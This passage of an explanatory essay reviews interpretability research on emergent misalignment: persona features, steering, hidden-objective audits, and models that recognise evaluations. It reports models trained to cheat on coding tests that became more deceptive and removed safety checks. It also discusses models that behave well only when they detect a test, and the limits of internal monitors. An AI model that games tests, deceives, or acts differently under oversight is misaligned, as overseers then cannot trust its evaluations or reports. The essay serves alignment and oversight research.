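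A better test comes from a model that was not used in the ranking. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as skipping or rewriting the tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The feature was a sign of problems that the main evaluation missed, since other evaluations showed that the model was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

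The toxic persona feature was only part of the mechanism. One form of deception was to answer confidently when a question required tools the model didn't have. Adding the toxic persona feature to GPT-4o did not increase this behavior, but adding a different feature, active on text about lying, did. The bad-advice models also misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data, and none of their patterns of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature.

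The feature also gave early warning when only part of the data was bad. It became clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result without a sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers from one fine-tuned model. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned, which is direct evidence that a feature can carry over between training sets. Soligo's team also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

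### Replications and exceptions in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned a reference model on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two cancels out changes caused by the field itself. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for the reference models.

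Steering with about 20% of the selected features could make an aligned model misaligned. The most powerful feature, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering with it raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while the highest rate from fine-tuning was 35%. The 62% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest result from about 30 features at several strengths, and the evaluation had only eight questions with 30 answers each.

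A baseline of randomly chosen features makes the overall result convincing. Steering with them produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20% in the three models tested, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. (The second range is low because most selected features did little.)

Reversing the misalignment was less predictable. In Gemma 2, subtracting one feature brought the misalignment rate close to 1% for all three kinds of bad advice. But features that were among the best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across all three. Steering an aligned model shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but fine-tuning may have caused it in another way, so an analyst has to intervene on the misaligned model itself to explain its behavior.

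How much a feature increased after fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. An analyst who kept only the features that changed most could therefore have discarded the most effective ones for steering.

Vetter and colleagues prioritized features that ranked highly for more than one kind of advice, which resembles choosing features for stability across environments. The comparison with random features doesn't show whether this helped, because the researchers also read a description of each feature and favored those about jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm.

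They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the causal features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. An analyst who looked only at which features a dataset activates would have predicted the same outcome for both. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data made the safety-trained GPT-4o misaligned only when it also made the model somewhat incoherent.

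### Looking for an unknown objective

In all these studies, the researchers knew what misbehavior they were looking for. Wang and colleagues say their task was relatively easy because they knew this, the fine-tuning was short, and they already had prompts that brought the behavior out. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They could not say how well they would have identified which of those 100 caused misbehavior, because steering tests need a behavior to measure.

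Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective came closer to the real problem, because several teams had to find out what was wrong with the model without being told. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the unknown behavior and trace it to the training data. The internal features helped these teams form a hypothesis, whereas in the maze experiments the researchers had supplied the cheese and corner hypotheses themselves.

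Tools for this purpose have since improved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the activation's information. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

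The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. The benchmark is also designed to contain something to find, so we can't use success on it to estimate how often a search that finds nothing has missed something.

### When every environment is a test

A developer can vary the language, format and topic of test prompts, but every prompt is still part of a test. If a model's behavior depends on whether it represents its situation as a test, that representation may have the same value in every environment the developer tries. The representation would then be like the silent term in the imaginary coin agent, which had no effect until a coin appeared behind the character.

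Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it represents the situation as a test and 60% when it doesn't. If it recognizes every test, its refusal rate is 99% in every environment, and the invariance test passes. If it recognizes only 5% of real conversations as tests (wrongly, of course), the rate in deployment is

0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 60% = 62%.

Adding more languages or topics won't reveal the problem as long as the model recognizes all the tests.

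Less recognizable tests would help. If the model recognizes 95% of the tests in one environment and 80% in another, it refuses 97% and 91% of the requests, so the rates are no longer equal. With an internal measure of recognition, the developer could also estimate the refusal rate separately for requests that the model does and doesn't recognize as tests. That would give the forecast of 62%, provided the measure is accurate and the two groups of requests are otherwise alike. The second condition is doubtful, because the most recognizable tests may also be the most blatant requests.

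A developer can also suppress the internal feature for "this is a test" and run the same prompts again. If the behavior changes, the developer has learned something that new prompts might not have shown. If it doesn't change, the reassurance is weaker, because the model could have a second representation of being tested that the edit leaves in place. In the maze network, the researchers missed some of the cheese-tracking parts, and some edits worked in only one direction.

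The laboratories already report this problem. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated, but its written output did not mention this. A developer who relied only on the text would have concluded that the model had not recognized those tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed very unlikely, and argues that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. In listing the limitations of that assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Finding no misalignment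 across many test environments is good evidence against the pervasive kind, which should appear in tests too, but much weaker evidence against misalignment that depends on a feature all the tests share.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for internal evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. They argue that standard behavioral safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under oversight while pursuing another goal. They also warn that partial understanding from interpretability can create false confidence, a risk that applies to any internal test that finds nothing.

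### Further training can change the mechanism

Even a sound conclusion about a mechanism applies only to the version of the model that was studied. Further training can change the output that the same activations produce, so a whole layer may fail the invariance test if we treat the versions before and after training as two environments.

A little training can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned one version on secure code and another on good health advice. After 35 small training steps, the misalignment score had fallen to 0.1% for the secure-code version and 0.5% for the health-advice version, so the two repaired models were nearly the same by that measure.

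The repaired models differed in other ways. After somewhat longer training, the model repaired with good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the fault's spread to other subjects while removing less of the fault itself. This time, coding requests were the environment that revealed the difference, so a developer who tested only general questions would have missed it.

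Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more misaligned. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on some harmless human-written datasets raised that rate to as much as three times its original level, mostly by making the same few kinds of bad answer more common.

Still, the features may survive fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's original training text, and its features remained useful after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how active the features were more than what they do. If so, a developer can track the same features from one version to the next. The researchers expect this to be harder after longer training, which may change the representations enough to require other tools. Repeating the interventions on each new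 version would show whether a feature still has the same effect.

### How reliable are internal monitors?

A developer can also watch internal features while a model is in use, rather than relying entirely on tests before deployment. The case for this has strengthened as written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of Anthropic's research plans from December 3, 2026, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

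The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. An internal monitor has the same problem as the probes that failed on new kinds of deception, since the feature it tracks has to keep its meaning on inputs that nobody used to build the monitor.

Anthropic has moved its interpretability research toward monitoring and finding the causes of bad behavior after it occurs. Its internal monitors can catch some problems that don't show up in a model's written output, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
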